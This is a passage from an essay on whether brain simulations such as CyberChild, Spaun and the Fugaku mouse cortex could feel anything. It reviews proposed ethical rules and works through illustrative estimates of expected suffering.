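M is the amount of milk in the stomach, S is the blood sugar level, and m and s are thresholds. A full bladder and an unchanged nappy also trigger the receptors. CyberChild has built-in drives to seek food and avoid discomfort. It can lift a bottle to its mouth and control urination by tensing a muscle. These abilities aren't enough to keep it alive, so it also has to signal its state to a human operator.

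Cotterill included connections that send a copy of each motor command back to the sensory areas, because he thought this feedback was vital to consciousness. He hoped to detect consciousness by watching for new reflexes or changes in how CyberChild communicated with the operator. In 2003 he reported that he had seen no sign of consciousness yet. He was still working on the hippocampus in December 2006 and died the following year. In a doctoral thesis, Gamez (2008) thought that nobody was likely to continue the project.

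### Spaun's rewards

Spaun, a network of 2.5 million spiking neurons described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith 2012), can do far more. It reads images of characters and draws its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, and the letter A followed by a digit indicates which one comes next. Spaun can copy handwriting, count, recall lists and complete number patterns like those in intelligence tests. It scored 88 percent on the patterns, after an adjustment for comparison with people, who scored 89 percent. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list best.

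One of the tasks involves reward. Spaun chooses between three options that pay off at random, some more often than others, and the odds can change from trial to trial. Models of this kind typically learn by a rule such as

new value = old value + a · (reward − old value)

where a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.1 and an option with a value of 0.5 pays nothing, its value falls to 0.45. In Spaun, simulated dopamine controls this kind of learning by changing the strength of connections. The four large models discussed above have nothing comparable.

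But the reward doesn't satisfy any need. Spaun's only inputs are images of characters, so it receives even the reward as a character. A long run of losses changes the strengths of some of its connections, but leaves it in no worse condition than a run of wins would. It also can't move its eye to look away from anything, or learn a new task.

A later version of Spaun, which Eliasmith describes in *How to Build a Brain*, has 6.3 million neurons and can adapt when the mechanics of its movements change. Such a change is the closest Spaun comes to an injury, but it only makes the drawing less accurate until the network corrects for it.

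### A mouse body without a mouse's needs

In 2015, the Human Brain Project connected a brain model to the body of a virtual mouse. According to Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Researchers Create A Simulated Mouse Brain in a Virtual Mouse Body* (2015), the scientists began with data on the positions of the mouse brain's 75 million neurons. They connected a simplified version with 200,000 neurons, one for every 375 in the real brain, to the virtual body's spinal cord, whiskers, eyes and skin. The project called the result "first steps" towards a virtual mouse, in an announcement that the think tank IEET reposted.

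The mouse was an early use of the project's Neurorobotics Platform, which CORDIS's *When virtual brain models meet real and simulated robot bodies* describes as a set of tools for connecting simulated brains and bodies. *Neurorobotics*, by Knoll and Gewaltig, describes the aim as a closed loop. Sensors send signals to the brain model, the model moves the body, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next; the Fugaku cortex has no such loop.

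A loop of this kind doesn't amount to a need. The virtual mouse had skin, but the model seems to have had nothing that worked as hunger, injury or reward. The announcement was mainly about connecting a brain model to a body, and it is unclear whether the mouse could do anything a hungry or frightened mouse would do. Brain models with bodies are still unusual. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that connecting brain models to interactive environments was not yet standard practice.

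### Why having something at stake could matter

It is hard to say why a pattern of firing in the Fugaku cortex would feel bad rather than good, because the pattern doesn't make the network seek or avoid anything. We could swap the labels "pain" and "pleasure" without contradicting any fact about the run.

The labels are harder to swap in CyberChild, because the hunger signal pushes the network towards the bottle and milk turns the signal off. If the baby gets no milk, its blood sugar keeps falling until it dies. The rest of the system therefore tends to end hunger, and pain has a similar role in animals. This fits accounts such as Solms's, on which feeling is about keeping a body within its limits. However, Solms thinks feeling begins in the brainstem, and the regions Gamez lists are all above it.

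Feeling doesn't seem to require a currently working body, though. Patients who wake during surgery under a paralysing drug can be in severe pain while unable to move, and many amputees feel pain in limbs they no longer have. But these people's brains developed in a body and still have the circuits that make a signal unpleasant and prepare an escape. Feeling may depend on those circuits rather than on a working body, and brains normally develop them by living in a body.

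An exact copy of an adult mouse's cortex might therefore preserve some of what makes things good or bad for a mouse, even without a body. The Fugaku cortex is much less likely to do so because its wiring is statistical.

### Is CyberChild more than a thermostat?

A thermostat also tends to end a certain state, since it turns on the heating when a room is cold. A robot vacuum cleaner is even more like CyberChild. It returns to its dock when its battery is low, backs away from stairs, and plays a sound when it is stuck. It therefore has something like a need, something like a danger and a way to call for help, but hardly anyone thinks it suffers.

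CyberChild seems different partly because of its labels. If Cotterill had called the hunger signal "variable 17", the program would have run exactly the same. *The China Brain & artificial sentience*, Elliott's course page on AI ethics, makes a similar point with the example of a program whose "pain register" a programmer can set to 8 or 9 without anyone minding.

If labels and simple feedback were enough, the argument would apply to many programs. One of Gamez's examples is IDA, which assigned US Navy sailors to new jobs. It had "guilt" about sending orders late and "anxiety" about failing to persuade a sailor to take a suitable job. Its creator, Stan Franklin, thought it was unlikely to be conscious but didn't entirely rule it out. Murray Shanahan trained a simulated robot to like cylinders of some colours and dislike others. The robot could predict the consequences of its actions and avoid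 actions that led to a disliked colour. Shanahan was also cautious about calling it conscious.

CyberChild's conflicting needs (drinking relieves hunger but later fills the bladder) are weak evidence of welfare, because a boiler that supplies both taps and radiators also balances conflicting demands. Cotterill's own test, whether CyberChild acquires new reflexes, is better because the programmer wouldn't have put those reflexes in directly. Cotterill gave CyberChild its pain receptors on purpose, whereas nobody designed a real baby's crying to imitate pain.

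But even new reflexes would be weak evidence. In 1998, James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats and gave one hind leg a shock whenever it extended. The rats learned to keep the leg bent, although the part of the cord that controlled it had no connection to the brain. This living tissue could detect a harmful event, act to prevent it and learn from the result, yet most people would still say that the rats felt nothing in that leg.

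It helps to separate two questions, because sentience requires both experience and valence:

chance of sentience = chance of any experience × chance that the experience has valence, if there is one

Sandberg's comparison is mainly relevant to the second factor. If CyberChild had experiences, hunger would be an obvious candidate for an unpleasant one, so we might put that factor at one half. But a thousand on-off units give little reason to expect any experience. If we put the chance of experience at one in a million, multiplying the two gives one in two million. For the Fugaku cortex, we might guess one in a thousand for experience and one in a hundred for valence, which gives one in 100,000.

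These numbers are invented, and other guesses would reverse the order. Someone who thinks that experience requires a lot of organised processing will probably rank CyberChild lower. It could rank higher if very simple systems can have experiences, as Chalmers has suggested even thermostats might, but anyone who accepts that view should also take seriously the possibility that vacuum cleaners have experiences.

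### Would a simulated seizure be bad for anything?

The Allen Institute presents the Fugaku cortex as a way to simulate diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's and watch damage spread through the network. CerebroSim has already run with an "epilepsy" setting, and the Blue Brain region produced epilepsy-like bursts that no one intended.

In a seizure, large groups of neurons fire too much and too closely in step. People often aren't aware of a seizure while it lasts. Gamez quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a man who froze in mid-sentence, then picked up a cup, drank from it and walked slowly to the door. When he finally responded to his name, he looked perplexed and said, "What?" He had apparently been unaware throughout. A seizure like this is bad mainly because of its effects on the rest of a person's life, such as accidents, confusion and fear of the next one. A simulated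 cortex with no body, memories or plans can't suffer any of those effects.

Some seizures feel bad even when nothing around the person is wrong. One that begins in or near the amygdala can start with sudden terror, and one in the insula can cause pain. This is the best reason to worry about simulated epilepsy, because the Fugaku model very probably includes an insula. But a patient's seizure disturbs a brain that can already feel pain, whereas nobody has found anything in the simulated network that makes a signal unpleasant.

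Sandberg told Ars Technica that a simulated seizure would suggest there was probably no consciousness, but that it would also be "getting closer to something that might be worrisome", presumably because a model with realistic seizures might also resemble a brain when it isn't having one. That would be a good reason to look closely at its normal activity. But seizure-like bursts are weak evidence that a model is close to a real brain, because almost any network of neurons that excite each other will burst if it has too little inhibition.

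Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that we judge the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, but an isolated cortex doesn't correspond to any whole animal. The closest comparison is a surgically disconnected hemisphere. If such a hemisphere had a seizure that couldn't spread or move the body, it would be hard to say whom the seizure harmed, unless the hemisphere had its own experiences.

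A seizure in CyberChild would be different. If most of its units switched on at once, it probably couldn't lift the bottle or signal to the operator, and its blood sugar would fall to zero. This would be bad for CyberChild in the limited sense that it couldn't get what its drives direct it towards. People who base moral status on agency might care about that even if CyberChild felt nothing, but they would need to explain why a robot vacuum cleaner with a jammed wheel doesn't matter in the same way.

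Simulated Alzheimer's disease could do even less harm to the Fugaku cortex. The disease harms people by destroying memories and abilities, and this model has learned nothing it could lose. If researchers connected a similar cortex to a body and let it learn to find food, the same damage could take away an ability it used to meet a need.

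## How have the scientists who build these simulations dealt with the question?

Henry Markram talked publicly about machine consciousness years before the Blue Brain Project published its column. Lehrer reported in *Out of the Blue* (2008), a magazine profile, that the team had simulated only one column, but Markram was already describing a complete brain. Markram said it would "do everything" if the team built it right. When Lehrer asked whether that included self-consciousness, Markram answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything." He also expected the computer to be talking within ten years.

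Markram planned to simulate a whole rat brain first, which he thought would take two years. He wanted to install it in a robotic rat so that the simulation's connections would change with what the robot sensed, and he hoped for a machine "that's a little bit unpredictable". Blue Brain never built the robot, which would have had a body and a history of learning that the large simulations lack.

Before the European Union chose the Human Brain Project for funding in 2013, Markram made the case for it in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He acknowledged "important ethical issues" and gave as examples a virtual brain with more cortical columns than a human brain and one that combined humanlike intelligence with enormous calculating power. Both are worries about creating something too powerful. Markram didn't mention the possibility of harming the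 virtual brain, although he wanted models that would fall ill as real brains do, and saw an advantage in being able to repeat experiments on them as often as researchers liked.

The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain* reports that at a conference in Montreal around 2014, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked whether Markram would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. Markram replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the Human Brain Project. That was a reasonable answer if the ethics part was going to produce a rule the modellers could apply.

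### What the ethics part published

The philosopher Kathinka Evers of Uppsala University led the project's work on ethics and society. In October 2014, she and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai published a paper in the journal *Neuron* on what a brain simulation can capture. Medical Xpress' *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014), a press release from Uppsala, gives the main argument. A brain is partly the product of its owner's experiences, so a simulation that ignores them will be severely limited. Including them would mean simulating a body that lives among other people, which Evers called "a daunting task".

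This posed a problem for the project's own plan, because Markram had written that its first whole-brain models would start at an arbitrary age and skip the years of development.

Dudai and Evers argued that a computer can never be conscious if consciousness depends on how living matter in particular is organised, but that it might be if organisation alone is enough. Seth and the functionalists disagree over roughly this question, and a laboratory can't wait for philosophers to settle it before deciding how to treat a model.

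In 2018 Michele Farisco, Jeanette Kotaleski and Evers examined whether large simulations could help doctors treat patients with disorders of consciousness, such as the vegetative state. In *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, they conclude that simulating consciousness seems possible in principle. By this they mean that a modeller can reproduce the brain activity that accompanies a conscious state, such as perception, without simulating the experience. They also think that modellers can aim only at a typical brain for now, because the interactions inside any particular brain are too irregular to copy exactly.

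Their proposal raises a problem they don't discuss. Examining patients who can't communicate is ethically difficult, so they suggest that a simulation could supply the missing data, and researchers could manipulate it as often as they liked. This is an advantage if the simulation feels nothing. But the more faithfully it reproduced a conscious brain, the less safely anyone could assume that, and the simulation couldn't consent any more than the patient could.

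Farisco and Evers later worked with the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux on *Is Artificial Consciousness Achievable?* (2024), which compares artificial systems with the evolved human brain. They thought AI was limited in its ability to copy human consciousness but might develop partial or quite different forms of consciousness. They argued that anyone who calls a machine conscious should specify what its consciousness has in common with ours.

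None of this work gave modellers guidance on what to do with a running simulation. The 2018 paper sets no rule for running a model and proposes no prior test or review. Uppsala's account of the 2014 paper mentions no such measures either, and the main advice in the 2024 paper is about wording. The project's ethics team did give practical guidance on other subjects, including a 2018 opinion on military, intelligence and security uses of brain research.

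### Sandberg's rule for virtual animals

Anders Sandberg, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, was not part of the project but had faced a similar question. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalled switching off his office computer one evening, realising that he was deleting a neural network, and wondering whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he crushed by walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

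Sandberg's paper on the ethics of brain emulations appeared online in April 2014. It deals with faithful copies of brains, which nobody has yet made for a mammal. Researchers will probably copy animals before people, so he considers how to treat virtual animals.

The moral status of virtual animals is uncertain partly because philosophers disagree about why real animals matter. Immanuel Kant thought that cruelty to a dog is wrong because of how it affects our treatment of people. Sandberg calls such views indirect theories. In a passage quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, he describes our duties under them as "merely indirect duties towards humanity". Other views base moral status on sentience or on having goals, and imply that we have duties to the animals themselves. Even if we knew which view was right, we would still have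 to find out whether a virtual animal can suffer or want anything.

Sandberg argues that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, someone who pinches the simulated tail of a mouse copied in software is acting on the same cruel impulse. On an indirect theory, this could be wrong even if the software feels nothing. But the argument only works if the person thinks of the software as a mouse, so it hardly applies to a researcher who lowers the inhibition in a settings file and then looks at a plot of spikes.

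Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it. He therefore argues, in words quoted by BioEdge, that we should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. We would then give a virtual mouse the care we owe to a laboratory mouse.

Research could still go ahead. Sandberg told Live Science that experimenters might give simulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain systems out of the model. In an interview carried by MacSurfer, he suggested that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, presumably because a programmer could block the right signals without side effects. He also wants researchers to ensure a high quality of life for virtual animals, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*. Painkillers wouldn't suit studies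 of pain itself, which would need a model that can be in pain.

The rule is hard to apply to today's simulations. The Fudan team modelled the Digital Brain on Jianfeng Feng, so taken literally, the rule would give it the protection owed to a human research subject, even though its brainstem is a collection of random networks. The Fugaku cortex has no single original, because its data come from many mice and it covers only part of a mouse's brain. Virtual painkillers would also have nothing to act on, because neither team has reported including opioid receptors. Both laboratories could claim to have already left out much of the pain system, though they didn't do so out of concern for the model's welfare.

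Sandberg also complained that modellers tend to assume by default that a model is "just a simulation" and can't feel anything. He thought they had several reasons for this. People who build a system easily come to believe they know everything about it, even though they have to run it to find out what it does. Raising the issue in a project meeting creates extra work and conflict. Once people have decided that something doesn't matter morally, they find it painful to change their minds. Sandberg wanted modellers to keep an open mind and avoid actions they might later regret. Otherwise, the same habit could lead them to dismiss a much better model too.

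*Can software suffer?*, Taylor & Francis's press release for the paper, compares emulation researchers with earlier researchers in stem-cell therapy and cloning. Those fields eventually got laws and review committees. Some philosophers want rules for artificial minds before anyone has built one.

### A ban or better protection

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Researchers would use the time to work out more precise restrictions, and governments could end the moratorium early or extend it.

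The argument for a ban is that researchers could cause suffering on an enormous scale by accident. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, attributes versions of this worry to Metzinger, Sander Beckers and John Basl. An engineering mistake could give an artificial mind terrible experiences. Its makers might not be able to tell that it was conscious, or what its experiences were like, so they wouldn't know to intervene.

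Metzinger's moratorium would clearly have covered CyberChild, which Cotterill built to search for consciousness. It would also have covered Blue Brain if we take Markram's 2008 claims literally. The Fugaku team has announced no plan to make a conscious cortex, so the moratorium would apply only if the team knowingly risked making one. The word "knowingly" creates a bad incentive, because a team that investigated the risk and found it small but real would have to stop, while a team that never investigated could carry on. To avoid this, a moratorium would have to set standards for the models themselves.

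Chomanski rejects both a ban and complete freedom. A ban would give up the possible benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people, and complete freedom would let bad researchers do as they liked. His main concern is how vulnerable a simulated being would be. He starts from a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A if three conditions hold:

1. B lacks something that it needs in order to flourish.
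2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

B is less vulnerable if it has other suppliers, if the thing supplied matters less, or if rules limit what A may do. A conscious simulation would be close to the extreme of vulnerability, because whoever controls the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy it. CyberChild depended on a human operator to stay alive, so it fits the definition almost literally, except that it is doubtful whether it could flourish. The Fugaku cortex is just as easy to delete, but it is hard to name anything it needs.

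Chomanski then looks at how well existing institutions protect vulnerable people and animals, and is mostly disappointed. Interest groups could gain control of licensing for the makers of simulations. Review boards like those for medical research are another option, but there is little solid evidence that they protect research subjects well. For humanlike simulations, he prefers a market in which simulated people earn money and pay competing firms to protect them. A simulated cat or dog couldn't hire a firm, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages.

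To win damages for cruelty, a plaintiff would have to convince a court that a program had suffered. Nobody knows how to show this, which is the same problem that led Sandberg to his rule. Lawsuits might work better if a law banned specific practices, such as running a certain kind of model without a review, because the plaintiff would only have to prove that the practice took place.

### Animal research law stops at living animals

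No existing law on animal experiments would support such a case. The main rules in Europe and the United States apply to living animals, and one of them leaves out most laboratory mice as well:

| Rules | What they protect | Living laboratory mouse | Simulated mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2010/63 | live vertebrates, some of their larval and foetal forms, and live cephalopods such as octopuses | covered | not covered |
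| UK Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods | covered | not covered |
| US Animal Welfare Act | certain warm-blooded animals, excluding mice and rats bred for research | not covered | not covered |
| US Public Health Service policy | live vertebrates in research that the service funds | covered | not covered |

The British Act lets ministers extend protection to more invertebrates, but they would need a new law to extend it to software. Under the Act, an animal counts as alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed, and neither event can happen to a program.

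Chomanski doubts that extending the American Act would help much. It already omits the species that laboratories use most, including mice, so legislators are unlikely to extend it to simulated mice. Some scholars also think that officials enforce it too weakly.

The US National Institutes of Health helped fund the Fugaku simulation. Running the simulated cortex did not require prior approval from an animal care committee, although experiments on living mice with the same money would have.

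The EU directive on animal research requires scientists to replace animal experiments with other methods where they can, to use fewer animals and to reduce their suffering. *No Pain, No Gain?* gives computer simulations as an example of a replacement, and puts the number of animals used in EU research at around 12 million a year. Replacing them is a clear gain at present, because a living mouse can certainly suffer and it is doubtful that any simulated cortex can. But the directive doesn't require anyone to check whether the replacement might be sentient too, so it would keep encouraging researchers to use more simulations even if they became sentient.

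### What the current projects have published

In the preface to their 2025 review of brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is mainly technical and doesn't examine ethical issues or questions about consciousness. They had certainly met people who cared about those issues, since they thank Sandberg for his help. They also thank Jianfeng Feng, and the five authors include Anton Arkhipov of the Fugaku project.

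A technical review can reasonably leave out the ethics, but then someone has to address them elsewhere. The group estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. That is few enough that they could discuss a common policy at a single conference.

In their November 2025 announcement of the Fugaku run, the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners list consciousness among the things that researchers could use the model to understand. They also say that scientists could test treatments "safely in a digital environment", presumably meaning safely for patients. They don't discuss whether the model itself could be harmed. Arkhipov says in the same announcement that the long-term goal is to model whole brains, eventually including human ones.

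A model can help explain consciousness without being conscious, if it reproduces the brain activity that accompanies consciousness in animals. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers had this use in mind. But a team that thinks its model is realistic enough for that could reasonably be expected to explain why it isn't realistic enough to feel anything. The Fugaku team could do so in a paragraph by pointing out that its cortex model has no brainstem or body and that its wiring is statistical.

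Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November 2026, is building a different kind of model, an AI that predicts brain activity and doesn't need simulated neurons to do so. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train it on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. At least for now, this makes it more like the language model trained on a diary than a copy of a brain. The team hopes that combining detailed recordings with behavioural data will reveal activity that the scanners can't resolve.

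*Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) doesn't mention the model's welfare in its sections on the model, open science and medical benefits. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was waiting for a review board's approval before recruiting human volunteers. Such boards protect people who take part in research, but it isn't their job to consider the welfare of a network trained on the results.

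Some emulation researchers, such as Linssen and Koene (2025) in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, write that a whole-brain simulation would raise questions about moral status. Linssen and Koene work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on moving minds to other materials, so they have more reason than most modellers to expect that a simulation could have a mind.

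An announcement that doesn't mention welfare is weak evidence of what the team thinks about it. Scientists at the Allen Institute or Stanford may have discussed the issue privately, and their public documents are no evidence of the views of researchers at Jülich, Fudan University or the Open Brain Institute.

### Why modellers think the question is premature

At the Montreal conference, Markram argued that the simulations of the near future would leave out too much. According to The McGill Daily, he said they would still be simpler than biology "by a factor of billions" and that it might take 100 years for technology to reproduce all the detail. Alan Evans, who had co-led the team that made a detailed three-dimensional map of a human brain, also thought that a computer system with human-level consciousness was a long way off.

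Markram's answer is hard to reconcile with his prediction in 2008 that he would have a talking computer within ten years. The factor of billions also matters less than it seems to, because most of the missing molecular detail may be irrelevant to feeling. If Larkum and Aru's dendritic theory is right, for instance, a few calcium channels in the right place matter more than much of the other detail. Markram and Evans may well have been right about the models of the time, but the newspaper doesn't report either of them naming a feature that would make the question worth asking.

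Dudai and Evers gave a better reason for doubt when they pointed out that a real brain has a body and a past. The large simulations still have neither. This objection would be much weaker if a detailed model learned from experience in a simulated body, which would be a reason to revisit the question.

In the 2018 paper, Farisco and his co-authors add that scientists don't share a definition of consciousness, so a modeller who wants to simulate it has no agreed target. The lack of an agreed definition is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a conscious simulation on purpose, but it would also make one built by accident harder to recognise.

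## How much weight should a small chance of feeling get?

Consciousness has no agreed definition, so nobody knows how to measure the chance that a simulation feels anything. The chance is probably tiny, but a laboratory still has to decide how to act on it. Some philosophers would give it a little weight, some want evidence before they give it any, and others would leave it out of the decision.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

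Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They compare this with drunk driving, which is wrong because it risks an accident, even though most drunk drivers get home without one. For the sake of argument, they treat a chance of at least one in a thousand as non-negligible. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) note that this is conservative, because philosophers have generally set lower thresholds. Sebo and Long find one in ten thousand more plausible.

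Giving a being some consideration doesn't have to mean giving it full consideration. On one version of the view, a being with a 10 percent chance of mattering gets a tenth of the weight it would get if we were certain it mattered. On a stricter version, we assume that the harm will happen and ask whether the benefits justify it, which is close to Sandberg's rule for virtual animals.

Whether the Fugaku cortex meets Sebo and Long's threshold depends on whether we apply it to the chance of consciousness or the chance of sentience. The comparison with CyberChild used invented figures of one in a thousand for the chance that the model has any experience, and one in a hundred for the chance that the experience has valence if there is one. On those figures, the chance of consciousness is exactly at the threshold, but the chance of sentience is one in 100,000, a hundredth of the threshold. Sebo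 and Long use consciousness as a stand-in for sentience because they expect it to be much harder to get from no experience to some experience than from neutral experience to pleasant or unpleasant experience. That is doubtful for a cortex with no brainstem, body or neuromodulation, because those may be what makes an experience good or bad.

We can also meet a duty to consider a being without changing what we do. In one of Sebo and Long's examples, a being has a one in forty chance of mattering morally, and an action has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does. The chance of harm is then one in 1,600, so we may ignore that effect, but only after checking. The Fugaku team could meet this duty by spending an afternoon on the question, and might well go on to run the model as planned.

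The Digital Brain has point neurons and a brainstem made of random networks, so a lower probability that it has any experience seems reasonable, say one in ten thousand. That is below the threshold of one in a thousand but just meets the lower threshold that Sebo and Long prefer.

### Emulations that don't exist yet

Bradley and Saad give much higher probabilities, but for a different kind of system, an imagined working emulation of a human brain in 2080 called Emma. They think it reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to an ordinary person's below 1 percent.

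Neither figure applies to a present simulation. Bradley and Saad cite the Fudan team's work and a human-scale model of the cerebellum as signs of progress, but they don't present either as a moral patient. They think coarse-grained emulations and brain-like chips could be built well before a detailed copy of a brain, so brain-based systems might deserve moral consideration sooner than the date in their story suggests.

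Emma is closer to the Fugaku cortex early in the story. She starts as a composite of thousands of brain scans, with many of her settings at the average, and her activity is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she believes or wants anything. Bradley and Saad say it is unclear whether she is conscious at that stage, though her resemblance to a human brain suggests she might be. The Fugaku cortex is also a composite, but a far cruder one, and nobody has trained it to be coherent.

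In a draft of the paper, Bradley and Saad (2024) complained that researchers often use large brain simulations to study disease with no apparent thought about the ethics. In their example, researchers who used a supercomputer to study Parkinson's disease remarked in passing that virtual interventions have none of the limits that apply to experiments on people.

### Evidence before precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) asks whether a system is a "sentience candidate" instead of setting a numerical threshold, because people don't agree on the probabilities. A candidate must have a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there must be enough evidence to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. If a system is a candidate, decision-makers must ask which precautions are proportionate to the risk. Birch would give that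 judgement to panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, because it depends on values as well as science.

Birch applies the test to emulated animals. A complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse would be a candidate if it moved through a real or virtual environment and behaved in the ways that make us attribute sentience to living mice. The Fugaku cortex fails this test because it isn't a complete emulation and doesn't behave at all. It is also unclear what a precaution would protect it from.

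The Digital Brain does no better. Under Birch's rule for brain tissue grown from stem cells, the tissue becomes a candidate if it develops a brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent of a brainstem would also count, but the Digital Brain's brainstem doesn't regulate anything.

Birch's second category, the "investigation priority", is for systems that don't qualify as candidates but might after further research, and that human activity might be harming. Nematode worms are in this category, so even a perfect copy of the nematode *C. elegans*, which the OpenWorm project aims to build, would be only an investigation priority. In 2014 the project put an early version into a Lego robot, which stopped when its nose sensor was triggered, although nobody had programmed it to.

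The Fugaku cortex is a borderline case for this category. It has no brainstem, and further study of the present model won't change that. But nobody has published a test of how it responds to a pulse, and its builders want to use it to study epilepsy. A modest investigation therefore seems worthwhile. There is less reason to investigate the Digital Brain.

### Numbers that nobody can check

On the third view, neither model's chance of feeling should affect what a laboratory does. Airlines work hard to reduce risks much smaller than one in a thousand, but they can estimate those risks from records of past accidents. A guess of one in 100,000 for a simulated cortex has no such basis, and someone equally well informed could say one in a billion. If a laboratory's decisions depended on guesses like these, anyone could control those decisions by imagining a large enough harm. Someone might claim,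 for example, that restarting a server has a one in a trillion chance of destroying a quadrillion minds.

Birch partly agrees, because there are so many very improbable theories, with such different practical implications, that considering them all would derail any serious discussion. When courts decide whether doctors may switch off a brain-dead patient's life support, for instance, they don't consider the theory that all living tissue can feel.

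Under this view, a team that never examines its model would never have to act, because a probability can stay unstable when nobody tries to improve the estimate. The view is more convincing as advice about what to do today than as a reason not to investigate whether a simulation has feelings.

### A minute of simulated cortex and a day of a mouse

Even invented numbers can show how a decision depends on its assumptions. A simple estimate is

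expected suffering = chance of sentience × seconds of experience × intensity

In the table, an intensity of 1 means the mild discomfort of living in a laboratory cage, averaged over a day, and 10 means strong distress. The chance for the Digital Brain combines a one in ten thousand chance that it has experiences with a one in a hundred chance that those experiences feel good or bad.

| | Chance of sentience | Seconds | Intensity | Expected suffering |
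|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mouse, one day | 1 (illustrative) | 86,400 | 1 (illustrative) | 86,400 |
| Fugaku cortex, one run | 1 in 100,000 (illustrative) | 60 (illustrative) | 10 (illustrative) | 0.006 |
| Digital Brain, timing run | 1 in 1,000,000 (illustrative) | 4 | 10 (illustrative) | 0.00004 |

On these assumptions, 14.4 million one-minute runs of the Fugaku cortex would equal one day of the mouse's mild discomfort. The next table changes one input for the Fugaku run at a time.

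| Input | Result if ten times smaller | Result if ten times larger | Range someone might defend (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | 0.0006 | 0.06 | zero to 1 in 100 |
| Simulated seconds | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 4 to 600 |
| Intensity | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 1 to 100 |

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. The chance of sentience matters most because people's estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of ten. A supporter of integrated information theory would put it at zero, while someone who thinks awake-like activity in a cortex is enough might put it at one in a hundred. The simulated time is the easiest input to settle, since the team could publish it.

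Short runs limit the possible harm, however likely sentience is. Even if we were certain that the Fugaku cortex was in strong distress for the whole minute, the result would be 600, less than 1 percent of the result for the mouse's day. This limit would not apply to a model that ran for months.

The estimate also assumes that any experience would be bad. Nothing known about the Fugaku cortex makes a bad experience more likely than a good one, and if the two are equally likely and equally strong, they cancel out in the estimate. A simulated seizure gives slightly more reason to expect a bad experience.

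### Simulated time or computing time?

The minute in the table is a minute of simulated time. Fugaku takes up to 32 minutes to compute it, and four simulated seconds of the Digital Brain took about four to eight minutes, depending on how fast its neurons fired. If these models felt pain, would it last for the simulated time or the computing time?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss the opposite case, a copied human mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. It would experience about 17 minutes in each second of clock time. They propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, we should measure it in subjective time. On this principle, a subjective minute of pain in the Fugaku cortex would count as one minute, however long the computer took to simulate it.

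Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against measuring pain by how long it feels. In one example, a student's steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and a few seconds seemed to the student like five minutes. A plausible explanation is that thoughts speed up in an emergency, making outside events seem slow by comparison. But Mogensen finds it hard to believe that a pain is worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are faster than usual. Some animals can also see faster changes than we can. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can detect a light flickering at up to 146 times a second, compared with about 60 for people. Mogensen doesn't think this kind of difference makes a pain worse either.

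If we use clock time instead, the result for the Fugaku run rises from 0.006 to about 0.19, and that for the Digital Brain rises by a factor of 65 to 119. The choice of clock therefore makes more difference than a tenfold change in any of the inputs. Even by clock time, it would take 450,000 Fugaku runs to equal the mouse's day.

A reader commenting on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum post about the paper, suggests imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. If the amount of suffering depends on clock time, the slower brain suffers twice as much, even though the events are the same. On the same assumption, moving the Fugaku model to a computer 32 times faster would remove 97 percent of any suffering without changing which spikes occur.

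Pauses make clock time even harder to defend for a simulation. A slow run is much like a fast run with a short wait before every step, while processors exchange spikes. If pausing a program over the weekend doesn't prolong its pain, it is hard to see why thousands of tiny waits would. Simulated time is therefore the better measure for anyone who thinks software can feel. People who think experience depends on the hardware have more reason to use clock time, but most of them don't think the simulated cortex feels anything.

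### Reruns and copies

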